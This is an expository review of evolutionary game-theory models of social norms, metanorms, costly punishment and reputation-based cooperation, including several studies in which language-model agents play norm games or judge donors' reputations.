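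A bystander who punishes the defector loses 2 points, while one who lets the defection pass now loses an average of 9 × 18 × S × V, or 162 SV. The bystander does better by ignoring the defection only if S times V is below 2/162, or about 0.012. In all five of Axelrod's runs, again of 100 generations, vengefulness rose, boldness fell to almost zero and the norm held. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

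A metanorm, which calls for punishing bystanders who do not punish free-riders, leaves open who will punish an agent that ignores the metanorm. *The evolution of metanorms* (Prietula and Conway, 2009) collects objections from several social scientists. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd wrote that metanorms push the problem up a level, Elinor Ostrom thought the argument circular, and Jon Elster doubted that people punish non-punishers very often. The sociologist James Coleman did give an example from London's financial district, where bankers who shun anyone who breaks their code of ethics may also have to shun anyone who keeps doing business with the offender. He thought such a system would be hard to maintain unless the community was very close and its members had much the same interests.

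### What happens in longer runs

Galán and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which would not have been feasible in 1986. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had reported. But it collapsed in more and more runs over time, and by the end it had collapsed in most of them. Mahmoud and colleagues put the figure at nearly 70 per cent. Initial conditions made no difference in the long run, because mutation can eventually take the population from any combination of traits to any other.

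To find out why, Galán and Izquierdo analysed a simplified version in which the traits can take any value between 0 and 1. It has two stable states. One is the collapse already described, with full boldness and no vengefulness. In the other, all agents are fully vengeful and have a boldness of 4/169, or about 0.024. Selection depends on relative scores, so this value comes from comparing the defector with the other agents. When all agents are fully vengeful, a defection on average changes the defector's score by 3 − 171S points and lowers each other agent's score by 1 + 2S, so the defector gains relative to the others as long as S is below 4/169.

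This state is fragile because it contains too few violations. Agents defect only when S is below 0.024, and in about half of those cases S is also below 0.012, where a bystander does better by not punishing. In the actual simulation, boldness can't be 0.024. It is usually zero, and then nobody defects. Every agent scores zero, vengeful or not, so selection no longer preserves vengefulness, and its average level drifts randomly depending on which agents are copied. If it is low when a bold mutant appears, the defector and the bystanders who fail to punish it go largely unpunished, so boldness spreads and the norm collapses.

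Recovery is even harder than in the norms game, because a vengeful agent now tries to punish all the bystanders as well. Among 19 constant defectors who never punish, a fully vengeful agent would lose an average of 988 points per generation by punishing, while each of the others would lose 234.

This explanation implies, oddly, that making defection more tempting should protect the norm. When Galán and Izquierdo raised the temptation from 3 points to 10, the norm held in almost all of 1,000 runs over 200,000 generations. Reducing the punishment for defectors had a very similar effect. By a rough calculation, a mutant with a boldness of 1/7 in a population that never defects does better than the others, on average, once their vengefulness has fallen below about 0.36 with a temptation of 3, or about 0.92 with a temptation of 10. With the higher temptation, defections therefore start again while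 almost everyone is still vengeful, the agents who let them pass get punished, and vengefulness recovers before it can drift far.

The agents in this model have no reason to punish except to avoid being punished themselves. Galán and Izquierdo point out that people may simply enjoy punishing a wrongdoer, so the model is not enough to conclude that real norms need regular violations.

Galán and Izquierdo also questioned Axelrod's payoffs. In a single round, an agent can gain 3 points by defecting and lose up to 171 for it, but it can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi had observed that people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but seldom at the colleagues who don't grumble. When Galán and Izquierdo divided the cost and the effect of metapunishment by ten, there was no longer a stable state with an established norm, and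 the norm soon collapsed. With this change, a bystander who ignores a defection loses 16.2SV points on average. That is less than the 2 points it would lose by punishing if SV is below 0.12, and hardly any of the defections that occur at low boldness are visible enough to bring SV above that level.

How agents reproduce also affects whether the norm survives. Galán and Izquierdo tried three other selection rules that also favour successful agents. In one, the program repeatedly draws two agents at random and copies the one with the higher payoff. All three rules leave more to chance than Axelrod's, so vengefulness drifts further between defections. With the random pairs, the norm was almost certain to collapse, and it did so quickly.

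Even the treatment of ties makes a large difference. When nobody defects, all scores are equal, and Axelrod's rule, taken literally, gives every agent two copies. Galán and Izquierdo's program made these copies and then deleted half of the new population at random. Mahmoud and colleagues give an example in which this step alone cuts average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in one generation. When they made a single copy of each agent instead, only 128 of 1,000 runs collapsed within a million generations. The exact proportion of collapses therefore matters little, because it depends on a detail that Axelrod never specified and that has no obvious counterpart in human society.

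Galán and Izquierdo found that the norm collapsed sooner when they cut the mutation rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. At the lower rate, mutations occurred only about once in eight generations, which left more time for undisturbed drift. Mahmoud and colleagues, however, found that collapse was most common at a rate of around 0.5 per cent, where it happened in eight runs out of ten, and that it didn't happen at all at 0.01 per cent. The way they handled ties probably explains the difference. If every agent leaves exactly one copy when scores are equal, a population without defectors can change only through mutation.

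Galán and Izquierdo expected the objection that a model's behaviour after several hundred thousand generations doesn't matter, since real societies don't keep the same rules for that long. They reply that nothing in the model determines how long a generation lasts, so nobody can say which part of a run corresponds to the short term. They also argue that short runs can show only whether metanorms delay a collapse, which hardly needs a model, and that nobody can tell whether long-run behaviour is important before looking at it. But if the length of a generation is undefined, nobody can show that a real group would ever reach the stage at which the norm fails, either. Their experiment with smaller metapunishments is better evidence against Axelrod's conclusion, because it doesn't depend on the long run.

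### One trait or two

In the metanorms game, an agent's vengefulness determines both how often it punishes defectors and how often it punishes bystanders who let defections go unpunished. Axelrod used this link to avoid needing a further level of punishment for agents who don't punish bystanders. An agent can't improve its payoff by ignoring bystanders while still punishing defectors, because a mutation that makes it more lenient towards one makes it more lenient towards the other. Axelrod wrote, "The trick, of course, is to link the two kinds of vengefulness." Without the link, he expected agents to stop punishing bystanders first and defectors later. Galán and Izquierdo agreed that the norm would then be unlikely to last.

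Prietula and Conway tested this by letting the two tendencies evolve separately in 100 runs of 1,000 generations, and the norm still appeared. Boldness, vengefulness towards defectors and the number of defections did not differ significantly from the linked version, while vengefulness towards bystanders settled about 40 per cent lower. They conclude that the link is unnecessary and that separate traits enforce the norm more efficiently. The experiment shows that a norm can become established without the link, but not that it would survive, because 1,000 generations is very short compared with the time most of the linked populations took to collapse.

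They also separated the traits in a version of the game with a strong group of 20 agents and a weak group of 10, in which defecting harmed only the other group. Agents punished defectors from the other group and bystanders from their own, and a punishment by a weak agent took only 3 points from a strong one instead of 9. Boldness stayed high in both groups with a single trait, but when the traits were separate, the strong group became more vengeful towards the weak one, whose average boldness fell to 1.6 on the scale from 0 to 7. The strong group went on defecting as before, while the metanorm kept its members punishing defections by the weak group.

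### Metanorms on networks

In Axelrod's game, any agent may see and punish any other. Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, placed 50 agents on networks and let them punish only their neighbours. To punish a bystander for not punishing a defector, an agent had to be linked to both, so metapunishment required three agents who were all linked to one another. A defection still harmed everybody, and agents copied successful neighbours.

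Across 6,000 networks, populations spent more time with an established norm when the average agent belonged to more triangles. For a given number of triangles, having more neighbours made the norm less likely. This makes sense, because neighbours who don't know each other add defectors to punish but nobody who would notice a failure to punish them. On one of the networks that Galán and colleagues describe in detail, the norm had collapsed 95 per cent of the time, and on another it was in force 95 per cent of the time. Some sparse networks did better than the mathematics predicted, perhaps because they happened to contain a dense cluster in which the norm could take hold. The results fit Coleman's view that metanorms belong in close communities.

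### Language models in the norms game

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, had seven GPT-4 agents play Axelrod's game as a conversation. Each agent either took a test honestly, for about 50 points, or cheated, for about 30 more. The program announced the scores, which revealed who had cheated, and the agents then discussed the results, speaking one at a time. The speaker could either name the next speaker or give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. The prompt described each agent's boldness and vengefulness in words, such as "5 out of 7".

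Groups with high boldness and high vengefulness punished the most, though the ten repetitions differed widely. In one, everybody punished everybody else, and in others nobody punished at all. In two, almost all the agents cheated, and those who punished cheating were themselves punished because the others judged that they were disrupting order. In two more, an honest agent punished a cheater and another cheater retaliated.

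This is closer to the reverse of a metanorm, although Horiguchi and colleagues call it a type of metanorm that emerged from discussion. Under Axelrod's metanorm, agents are punished for failing to punish violations, but here they were punished for punishing them. Retaliation by cheats against an honest agent is antisocial punishment, meaning punishment aimed at cooperators. The game also had no separate step for dealing with bystanders, and its payoff table shows no loss to the other agents when somebody cheats, so the social dilemma is largely missing.

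A further experiment added selection over 40 generations. The two highest-scoring agents left two copies each, the middle three left one each, and one agent's boldness or vengefulness changed at random. Both traits ended up fluctuating around intermediate values, and punishment rose before settling. Horiguchi and colleagues then replaced the numerical traits with personality descriptions of about ten words, which the model rephrased from one generation to the next. The cheats soon disappeared in two of five trials, but in another a large share of the agents cheated. Anagnou and Salge accept that language models can evolve metanorms in this setting, but object that the researchers supplied both the payoffs and the selection rule, which largely determine the outcome. The result is early and needs repeating, because it comes from seven agents, one model and five trials.

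Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, built the metanorm into the agents instead of waiting for it to emerge. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate out in groups of four and split the bill, so each was tempted to order the expensive meal. The prompt assigned every agent one of four strategies, which came from a 1992 mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

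- Moralists order the cheap meal and punish defectors, agents who fail to punish defectors, and agents who fail to punish those non-punishers.
- Cooperator-punishers order the cheap meal and punish only defectors.
- Easy-going cooperators order the cheap meal and never punish, which makes them second-order free-riders.
- Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until somebody punishes them, and the cheap one ever after.

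Reluctant cooperators took over when the prompt left the size of the punishment to the model, but died out when it specified that punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3 or 6. In two of the four runs with specified punishments, moralists replaced everyone else. In the other two, moralists and cooperator-punishers both survived. With no defectors left, these two strategies earned the same, so their shares fluctuated at random, much as vengefulness does in Axelrod's game when nobody defects. The agents followed their assigned strategies without error and switched between them according to the usual imitation formula, so the experiment tests Boyd and Richerson's strategies more than it tests the language model. It was also small, with six runs of ten rounds each.

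## How costly punishment can survive competition

In 1992, Boyd and Richerson used a model to show how punishers can survive competition from cooperators who never punish. They warned in their paper's title that punishment could stabilise cooperation "or anything else". Warnakulasuriya and colleagues took their moralists from this model. Later models dropped some of its assumptions and added others.

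### Punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour

In Boyd and Richerson's model, a large population forms groups at random. Each group repeatedly plays a public goods game with a punishment stage after every round. Strategies that earn more become more common.

Agents who punish only free-riders can establish themselves if the group stays together long enough for them to gain more from reformed free-riders' contributions than they lose by punishing. They remain a minority, though, because second-order free-riders, who contribute but don't punish, earn more. Moralists remove that advantage by punishing second-order free-riders too.

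Suppose four moralists follow a rule that each must destroy five of its own tokens every round and spend one token to take three from any violator. A moralist that keeps its five tokens loses nine to the other three. One that destroys its tokens but doesn't punish a violator saves one token, but loses six because the two remaining moralists punish it too. Obeying is therefore the best choice for each moralist, although the rule makes everyone five tokens poorer. The same reasoning applies if the rule requires a contribution to a common pot instead, provided that obeying costs less than being punished.

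When everyone obeys a rule, moralists have no one to punish, so enforcing it takes no effort. But in a population that ignores the rule, a lone moralist has to punish everyone and soon disappears. Both states therefore persist, and which one a group is in depends on its history. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022) lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that such enforcement can maintain. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, where almost everyone in a village used the same sharecropping terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. This pattern fits the model, although the survey doesn't show that punishment kept the terms in place.

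The model doesn't explain how moralists become common, and it deals with non-punishers only by adding endless levels of punishment. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, wrote that this recursion "seems like a mathematical trick".

### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd replaced the endless series with a limited number of punishment stages. At stage 1 agents can punish free-riders, at stage 2 those who didn't punish at stage 1, and so on. An agent learns separately how to behave at each stage, partly by copying whoever earns more and partly by copying whatever most others do. If *p* is the share of agents who cooperate or punish at a given stage, it changes by

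$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\left[(1-\alpha)\,d + \alpha(2p-1)\right]$$

where *d* is the payoff advantage of doing so, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and α is the weight on copying the majority.

If almost everyone cooperates and nobody punishes, *d* is −1 and *p* is close to 1, so cooperation survives only if α is above one half. Henrich and Boyd rule that out, because a population that conformist would never adopt anything new. Punishing is much easier to maintain. When free-riding doesn't pay, the only offences are occasional mistakes, so a punisher earns almost as much as a non-punisher and a little conformity makes up the difference. Mistakes that also go unpunished are rarer still. For groups of *N* agents who each err with probability *e*, the conformity needed at stage *i* is approximately

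$$\alpha_i \approx e\,\frac{\text{cost of punishing}}{\text{cost of being punished}}\,(Ne)^{i-1}$$

With groups of 20, an error rate of 1 per cent and a punishment that costs the punisher one token and the punished agent three, α has to exceed 0.0033 at stage 1, 0.0007 at stage 2 and 0.0001 at stage 3. The threshold keeps falling at higher stages, so any positive α is enough at some stage. Once punishment is stable at that stage, agents who fail to punish at the stage below earn less, which makes punishment stable there too, and so on down to cooperation itself. The result requires the error rate *e* to be smaller than 1/*N*, so with 1 per cent errors it applies only to groups of fewer than 100.

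Conformity can also make up for weak penalties. If punishment by the whole group takes away only 80 per cent of what a free-rider saves by not contributing, cooperation still survives when α is above about 0.17. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may help explain why Americans pay more tax than the expected penalties would justify.

At the higher stages, occasions for punishment are rarer, so less conformity is needed, but agents also have fewer chances to see what the majority does. The model still lets them copy a disposition that their neighbours may never have displayed. Universal free-riding without punishment is also stable in this model, so something else has to explain why cooperative groups spread.

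### Competition between groups

Henrich and Boyd argue that cooperative groups produce more, grow faster, field larger armies and attract imitators. In 2003 Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson simulated this kind of competition without conformity. *Model 11*, a tutorial on cultural group selection, recreates their simulation in code.

The tutorial's standard set-up has 128 groups of four. One group starts with punishers only and the other 127 with free-riders only. Every agent has a baseline payoff of 1, and cooperating reduces it by 0.2. Each punisher takes 0.2 from every free-rider in its group and loses 0.05 for each one it punishes. Agents then tend to copy those with higher payoffs, choosing from outside their group 1 per cent of the time and from within it otherwise. Each group fights another about once in 67 periods. The group with fewer free-riders is more likely to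 win, and a copy of the winning group replaces the loser.

The table shows the payoffs within three possible groups when nobody makes a mistake.

| Group | Punisher | Cooperator who never punishes | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators, two free-riders | – | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Two punishers, two free-riders | 0.70 | – | 0.60 |
| Two punishers, one cooperator, one free-rider | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

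In the last group, the second-order free-rider, who cooperates but never punishes, does best. But the punishers' disadvantage shrinks as free-riders disappear. With no free-riders and a 2 per cent error rate, a punisher earns only 0.003 less per period than a second-order free-rider. In a group without punishers, a cooperator earns about 0.2 less than a free-rider, however rare free-riders are. Contests once in 67 periods are frequent enough to offset a loss of 0.003 but not one of 0.2.

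Boyd and his co-authors found that punishment let cooperation survive in much larger groups than competition between groups could support alone. This advantage disappeared when punishing reduced a punisher's payoff by a fixed amount, regardless of how many free-riders there were. The result also depends on groups mixing very little, because mixing erases the differences between groups that competition acts on.

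Contests between groups could also explain why groups enforce contributing instead of burning tokens. Any rule can be stable within a group, but competition favours groups whose rules help them. This competition can be non-violent, and *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* counts migration and the imitation of prestigious groups as forms of it.

### The option to stay out

In 2007, Christoph Hauert and colleagues proposed a solution that lets agents abstain from the public goods game and take a small fixed income instead. It needs neither conformity nor separate groups.

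Suppose abstainers in the four-player example earn 25 tokens, less than the 32 that full contributors earn but more than the 20 that everyone gets when all free-ride. Free-riding spreads among contributors as before, and then abstaining earns more. When most agents abstain, two contributors who happen to meet earn 32 again, so the population cycles from cooperators to free-riders to abstainers and back.

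Punishers can enter this cycle when most agents abstain, because there are hardly any free-riders to punish. Free-riders can't invade a population of 100 punishers if agents almost always copy a higher payoff and mutations are so rare that each mutant either takes over or vanishes before the next one appears. A free-rider grouped with three punishers who each spend two tokens punishing it ends with 26 tokens, while punishers in groups without a free-rider earn 32.

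| Everyone is | Newcomer that can take over | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator who never punishes | Free-rider | 1 |
| A cooperator who never punishes | Punisher | 1/100 |
| A free-rider | Abstainer | 1 |
| An abstainer | Cooperator who never punishes | 1/2 |
| An abstainer | Punisher | 1/2 |
| A punisher | Cooperator who never punishes | 1/100 |

When a newcomer earns the same as the residents, only luck decides whether its strategy takes over, and the probability is 1/100. A lone contributor among abstainers has no partner and earns 25, like everybody else. Its strategy is equally likely to die out or to spread to a second player, and once two players use it, they earn more than the abstainers.

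These probabilities determine how long each state lasts. The population consists of punishers about 94 per cent of the time and spends about 2 per cent in each of the other states. Cooperators who never punish eventually replace the punishers by drift, and free-riders soon replace them, but abstention then gives punishers another chance to take over. If agents can't abstain, no other strategy can invade a population of free-riders.

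The abstainer's payoff has to be higher than what each player gets when everyone free-rides and lower than what each gets when everyone contributes. In many real dilemmas, such as those over a shared climate, nobody can opt out.

### Paying for punishment in advance

In a 2010 model, Karl Sigmund and colleagues kept the option to abstain and compared two ways of paying for enforcement. Individual punishers pay when they fine somebody. Pool punishers pay before each game into a fund that covers the cost of fining players, much as people pay for a police force.

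Suppose pool punishers each pay two tokens a round into the fund, while individual punishers spend two tokens on each free-rider. If everyone contributes, individual punishers earn 32 tokens and pool punishers 30. A cooperator who refuses to pay into the fund saves two tokens every round. If players fail to contribute by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, a cooperator who leaves individual punishment to others saves an average of only 0.06 tokens a round. When the fund fined only free-riders, individual punishers therefore prevailed over pool punishers.

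Fining players who didn't pay into the punishment fund reversed the result. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, explain that a fund paid before the game exposes second-order free-riders even when there are no free-riders to punish. Individual punishment doesn't expose them in that case, so the willingness to punish can be lost through drift, as vengefulness was in the metanorms game. The fund prevents this drift, and it also fines individual punishers, who haven't paid in. Pool punishers therefore took over in Sigmund and colleagues' model. Their enforcement is more stable, although their populations earn less.

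### Punishers with neighbours

In the models discussed so far, any agent could meet any other member of its group or population. On a lattice, agents play with and copy only their immediate neighbours, so agents with the same strategy form clusters. Clusters of cooperators who never punish (second-order free-riders) shrink where they border free-riders, while clusters of punishers can hold their ground or expand. The free-riders therefore eliminate the non-punishing cooperators before these can outcompete the punishers, but only if the two kinds of cooperator live mostly apart.

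Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, used such a lattice to study where punishers should concentrate their effort. Each agent belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. Contributing costs 1, and the pot is multiplied by 2.5. The population contains free-riders, cooperators who never punish, conventional punishers who always levy the same fine, and responsive punishers who sometimes double it at double the cost. In one design, responsive punishers double the fine when at least half the group contributes, and in the other, when less than half does.

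With a basic cost of 0.4 per punishment, free-riders lost control once the basic fine passed 0.54 when responsive punishers escalated in uncooperative groups. When they escalated in cooperative groups, the threshold was 0.46, about 15 per cent lower. At a fine of 0.5, on a lattice that began as four equal bands, escalation in cooperative groups eliminated free-riders and left a population of 49.5 per cent conventional punishers, 43 per cent responsive punishers and 7.5 per cent cooperators who never punish. Escalation in uncooperative groups, with the same fine and starting pattern, ended in universal free-riding. Punishers who escalated deep inside free-rider territory incurred high costs and converted few neighbours, whereas those at the edge of a cooperative cluster gained neighbours who helped to defend the newly gained sites.

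The abstract presents the 15 per cent as a saving over uniform punishment, but it is the difference between the two escalation rules. A lower basic fine also doesn't show that the population spends less on punishment, because at the threshold of 0.46, responsive punishers in cooperative groups impose a fine of 0.92 at a cost of 0.8 to themselves each time. The 15 per cent gap narrowed to about 10 per cent when the lattice started as uniform blocks of 20 by 20 agents. Once the basic cost of punishing passed about 0.7, free-riders won under both designs. With a multiplication factor of 4 and a basic cost of 0.9, clustering alone supported cooperation in about half the population, and punishers almost disappeared. The advice to concentrate punishment at the border is plausible, but the numbers are specific to this lattice.

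Making punishment cheaper for the punisher may not help the group. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), human participants who could punish for free punished too much. In the first experiment, groups earned more in both conditions that charged punishers one cent than when punishment was free.

### When free-riders punish cooperators

In most of these models, only free-riders and non-punishers can be punished. The rules of the games don't require this restriction, and people in laboratory experiments sometimes punish cooperators. In 2011 David Rand and Martin Nowak removed the restriction from the model with abstainers. Each agent could contribute, free-ride or abstain, and could punish any combination of the three types, giving 24 possible strategies. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of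 conditions.

The table of takeovers shows why the result is fragile. Punishers had an opportunity to spread because two contributors could always start earning more than the abstainers around them. Abstainers who fine contributors can block that step, and free-riders who fine abstainers can block the one before it. Rand and Nowak concluded that agents use punishment mostly to protect themselves against competitors. Rand and other colleagues had reported a similar failure in 2010 on lattices, where clustering no longer allowed punishment to promote cooperation once agents could also punish cooperators.

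Julián García and Arne Traulsen replied in 2012 that agents who stay out of the game should be unable to punish or be punished. When they added this restriction, cooperation backed by punishment returned, even though free-riders could still punish cooperators. Their argument is convincing if abstaining means living alone, but less so if the abstainer is a neighbour who can still do damage.

Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc pointed out in 2017 that antisocial punishment also has a second-order free-rider problem. Free-riders who punish cooperators lower their own payoff, while other free-riders benefit without punishing. In their lattice simulations, this weakened the antisocial punishers enough to make ordinary punishment effective again.

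Information about past behaviour can also help punishment survive. Hilbe and Traulsen showed in 2012 that punishment aimed at free-riders can evolve if agents know who punishes and contribute when they expect to be punished. Punishers then gain contributions by punishing free-riders but gain nothing by punishing cooperators. However, Dasgupta and Musolesi note that when agents choose partners by reputation, an agent may punish a cooperator to damage a rival's reputation, depending on how much the unjust punishment would harm its own.

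Boyd and Richerson's result still holds when the rule forbids contributing, because moralists can enforce that rule like any other. Competition between groups could in principle eliminate such a rule, since a group that enforced it would be full of free-riders and lose most of its contests.

### What the models assume

In all these models, punishers can see without error who contributed, and in nearly all, agents can compare payoffs before copying. The models differ in what else agents have to know, who meets whom, and how much payoff punishers lose once free-riding has almost disappeared.

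| Model | Further information needed | Group structure | Cost when free-riding is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd and Richerson | Who failed to punish, at every level | Random groups that play repeatedly | Almost none |
| Henrich and Boyd | What the majority does at each punishment stage | Random groups that play once; competition between groups needed for cooperation to spread | Very small, and smaller at each stage |
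| Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson | None | Many separate groups with little mixing; winners replace losers | Very small |
| Hauert and colleagues | None | One population with random groups and a paid exit | Almost none |
| Sigmund and colleagues, fund | Who paid into the fund | One population with random groups and a paid exit | The full fee every round |
| Lee and colleagues | Share of contributors in each group | Fixed neighbours on a lattice | Small, but doubled per offence in cooperative groups |

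## Reputation and trust among strangers

Fining a free-rider reduces the punisher's own payoff, whereas refusing to help one avoids the loss that helping would bring. Agents that meet repeatedly can retaliate by refusing help, but in a large population an agent may never meet the same partner twice. It can still decide whether to help a partner based on how that partner treated others, which is the basis of indirect reciprocity.

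Researchers usually study reputation among strangers with the donor game. A randomly chosen donor either pays a cost *c* to give a randomly chosen recipient a larger benefit *b*, or does nothing. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, an agent that gives once and receives once gains 4, while one that only receives gains 5. The recipient can never repay the donor, so giving makes sense only if it affects how other agents treat the donor later.

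### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, gave every agent a public score that starts at zero, rises by one when the agent helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each agent also has a number *k* as its strategy, and helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*. In one simulation with 100 agents, helping added 1 to the recipient's payoff and took 0.1 from the helper's, and each agent took part in an average of only 2.5 interactions per generation. After 166 generations, every agent had a *k* of 0 and so helped anyone whose score wasn't negative.

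For cooperation to last, enough agents have to know each other's records. Suppose that only an agent's last act as donor counts, that a donor knows a given recipient's record with probability *q*, and that donors help when they know nothing. Helping costs *c* now. It makes a difference later only if the next donor knows about it, so over a long game it brings in an average of *qb*. Helping therefore pays if

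$$q > \frac{c}{b}$$

If donors give up 1 unit for the recipient to gain 5, they have to know the recipient's record more than one time in five. This condition gets harder to meet as groups grow. When about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up, on average over time, 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100.

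Even with full information, cooperation didn't last once the simulation included mutation. Unconditional cooperators, who are the second-order free-riders in this game, could spread by drift while there were no defectors, as they can among tit-for-tat players. Defectors then exploited them.

### When a just refusal looks like an offence

Image scoring also gives agents a reason to help defectors. Helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 5. If an agent with a good record refuses to help a known free-rider, it saves 1 point, but observers record only that it refused. The next donor then refuses to help the agent, which misses out on 5 points. Helping the free-rider would have left it 4 points better off. The donor that turned the agent down now has a refusal on its own record, so another donor may refuse to help it.

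A single mistake can start the same chain. Suppose all agents donate only to recipients with good records, everyone knows everyone else's latest record, and one intended donation in a hundred fails. A donor ends up with a good record only if its recipient had one and the donation goes through, so the share of agents with good records shrinks by 1 per cent each time all agents have acted as donors. The share halves after about 69 such rounds and keeps falling towards zero.

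The remedy is to consider the recipient's standing as well as the donor's act. Under a rule called simple standing, refusing a recipient in bad standing leaves the donor in good standing, and only refusing one in good standing counts against the donor. With the same error rate, about 99 per cent of agents stay in good standing.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that work. A rule of this kind has to judge eight cases, because the donor can help or refuse, and donor and recipient can each be good or bad beforehand. Combined with every way of acting on these reputations, that makes 4,096 strategies. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, maintain cooperation despite errors when everyone shares the same opinion of everyone else. All eight agree on five of the cases:

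- Helping a good recipient earns a good reputation, even for a donor who was bad before.
- Refusing a good recipient earns a bad reputation, whatever the donor's reputation was.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.

The three remaining cases all involve bad recipients, and the eight rules cover every combination of answers to them.

### When opinions are private

In real populations, people form their own opinions of others and sometimes get them wrong. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated this with 50 agents who each kept a private list of who was good. An agent observed an interaction between others with probability 0.9 and misread what it saw 5 per cent of the time. Each of the leading eight rules competed against unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors under payoff-biased imitation,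 with the benefit of cooperation set at five times its cost. The last column of the table gives the share of time the population spent using each rule.

| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Share of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30 |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89 |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5 |
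| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1 |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5 |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0 |
| L7 | Good | Bad | Bad | 24 |
| L8 | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50 |

The four rules that almost vanished are the ones under which a bad donor becomes good by refusing to help another bad agent, which defectors do whenever they meet each other. In a population with equal numbers of the three strategies, agents using these four rules judged 31 to 50 per cent of defectors to be good. L8 survives half the time only because its users end up thinking everyone is bad and never help, so they behave just like defectors. Consistent standing did best by far, but even under that rule the average cooperation rate seldom passed 65 per cent.

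Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, explain how one mistake spreads. Suppose a good donor helps a good recipient, but one of two observers wrongly thinks the recipient is bad. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, both observers still consider the donor good, so their disagreement doesn't spread. Under the other four rules, the mistaken observer now considers the donor bad too, so the observers disagree about two agents. The spread eventually stops under consistent standing and L5, because a bad donor can regain a good reputation by helping anyone. It continues under stern judging, and only half the population ends up considering the average agent good.

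By this account, simple standing should do well, and a population that already uses it does cooperate at a very high rate. But its users also approve of agents who help everybody. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculate that when errors are rare, the four lenient rules resist both unconditional cooperators and defectors only if the benefit is less than twice the cost. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, the benefit was five times the cost, and a rule also had to re-establish itself after defectors had taken over, which is harder than keeping out a few newcomers.

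Misreading especially hurts agents that choose whom to cooperate with, because they sometimes refuse to cooperate. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated different moral types with language models and found that unconditional cooperators avoided this problem, since they did nothing that others could misread and their reputations settled quickly.

### Language models as judges

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 language models to judge people who helped or refused others. Each of the 43,200 prompts described a donor's choice, stated the model's earlier opinion of the recipient and asked whether the donor was now good or bad. When the recipient was good, all the models except Llama 2 7B followed the leading eight norms. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient, but they disagreed about refusing one. Their judgments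 ranged between image scoring, under which such a refusal is bad, and simple standing, under which it is good. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing.

The researchers then used these judgements as the reputation rule in a simulated population of 100 simple agents. When reputations were public, cooperation averaged about 96 per cent for judgements close to stern judging, 75 per cent for those close to simple standing and 51 per cent for those close to image scoring. Only Llama 3.3 70B's judgements were close to stern judging. They produced the most cooperation when reputations were public and almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements, which were close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both cases.

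When Pires and colleagues told a subset of the models to choose judgements that would maximise cooperation, all of these models moved towards image scoring. Image scoring is a sensible choice if opinions are private, but a poor one if everyone shares them. The models' judgements also varied with the context of the story and, to a lesser degree, with the gender and apparent cultural background of the names. The effect on cooperation is a prediction from the simulation, since no people took part.

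### The trust game

The donor game leaves out exchanges in which the recipient could repay, such as paying a seller in advance. Economists study these with the trust game, which *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020) traces to a 1995 study by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe. An investor receives $10 and sends any part of it to a trustee. The amount sent is tripled, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half, both finish with $15. If the trustee returns nothing, it has $30 and the investor has nothing. A trustee who cares only about money and plays once will keep it all, so the investor should send nothing, which leaves both with less than if they had split the $30.

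In the trust game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, only the investor can be cheated. The game therefore measures trust, by the amount the investor sends, separately from trustworthiness, by the share the trustee returns. The investor profits only if the trustee returns more than a third of what it receives.

Reputation can make honesty pay here too. Suppose investors send $10 to any trustee they don't know to be a cheat, and honest trustees return half. An honest trustee earns $15 a game, while a cheat earns $30 from each investor who hasn't heard about its cheating and nothing from the others. If *w* is the chance of another game and *q* is the chance that an investor has heard about the cheating, honesty pays when *wq* is at least 1/2. When *w* is 0.9, more than half of investors must know about the cheating for honesty to pay.

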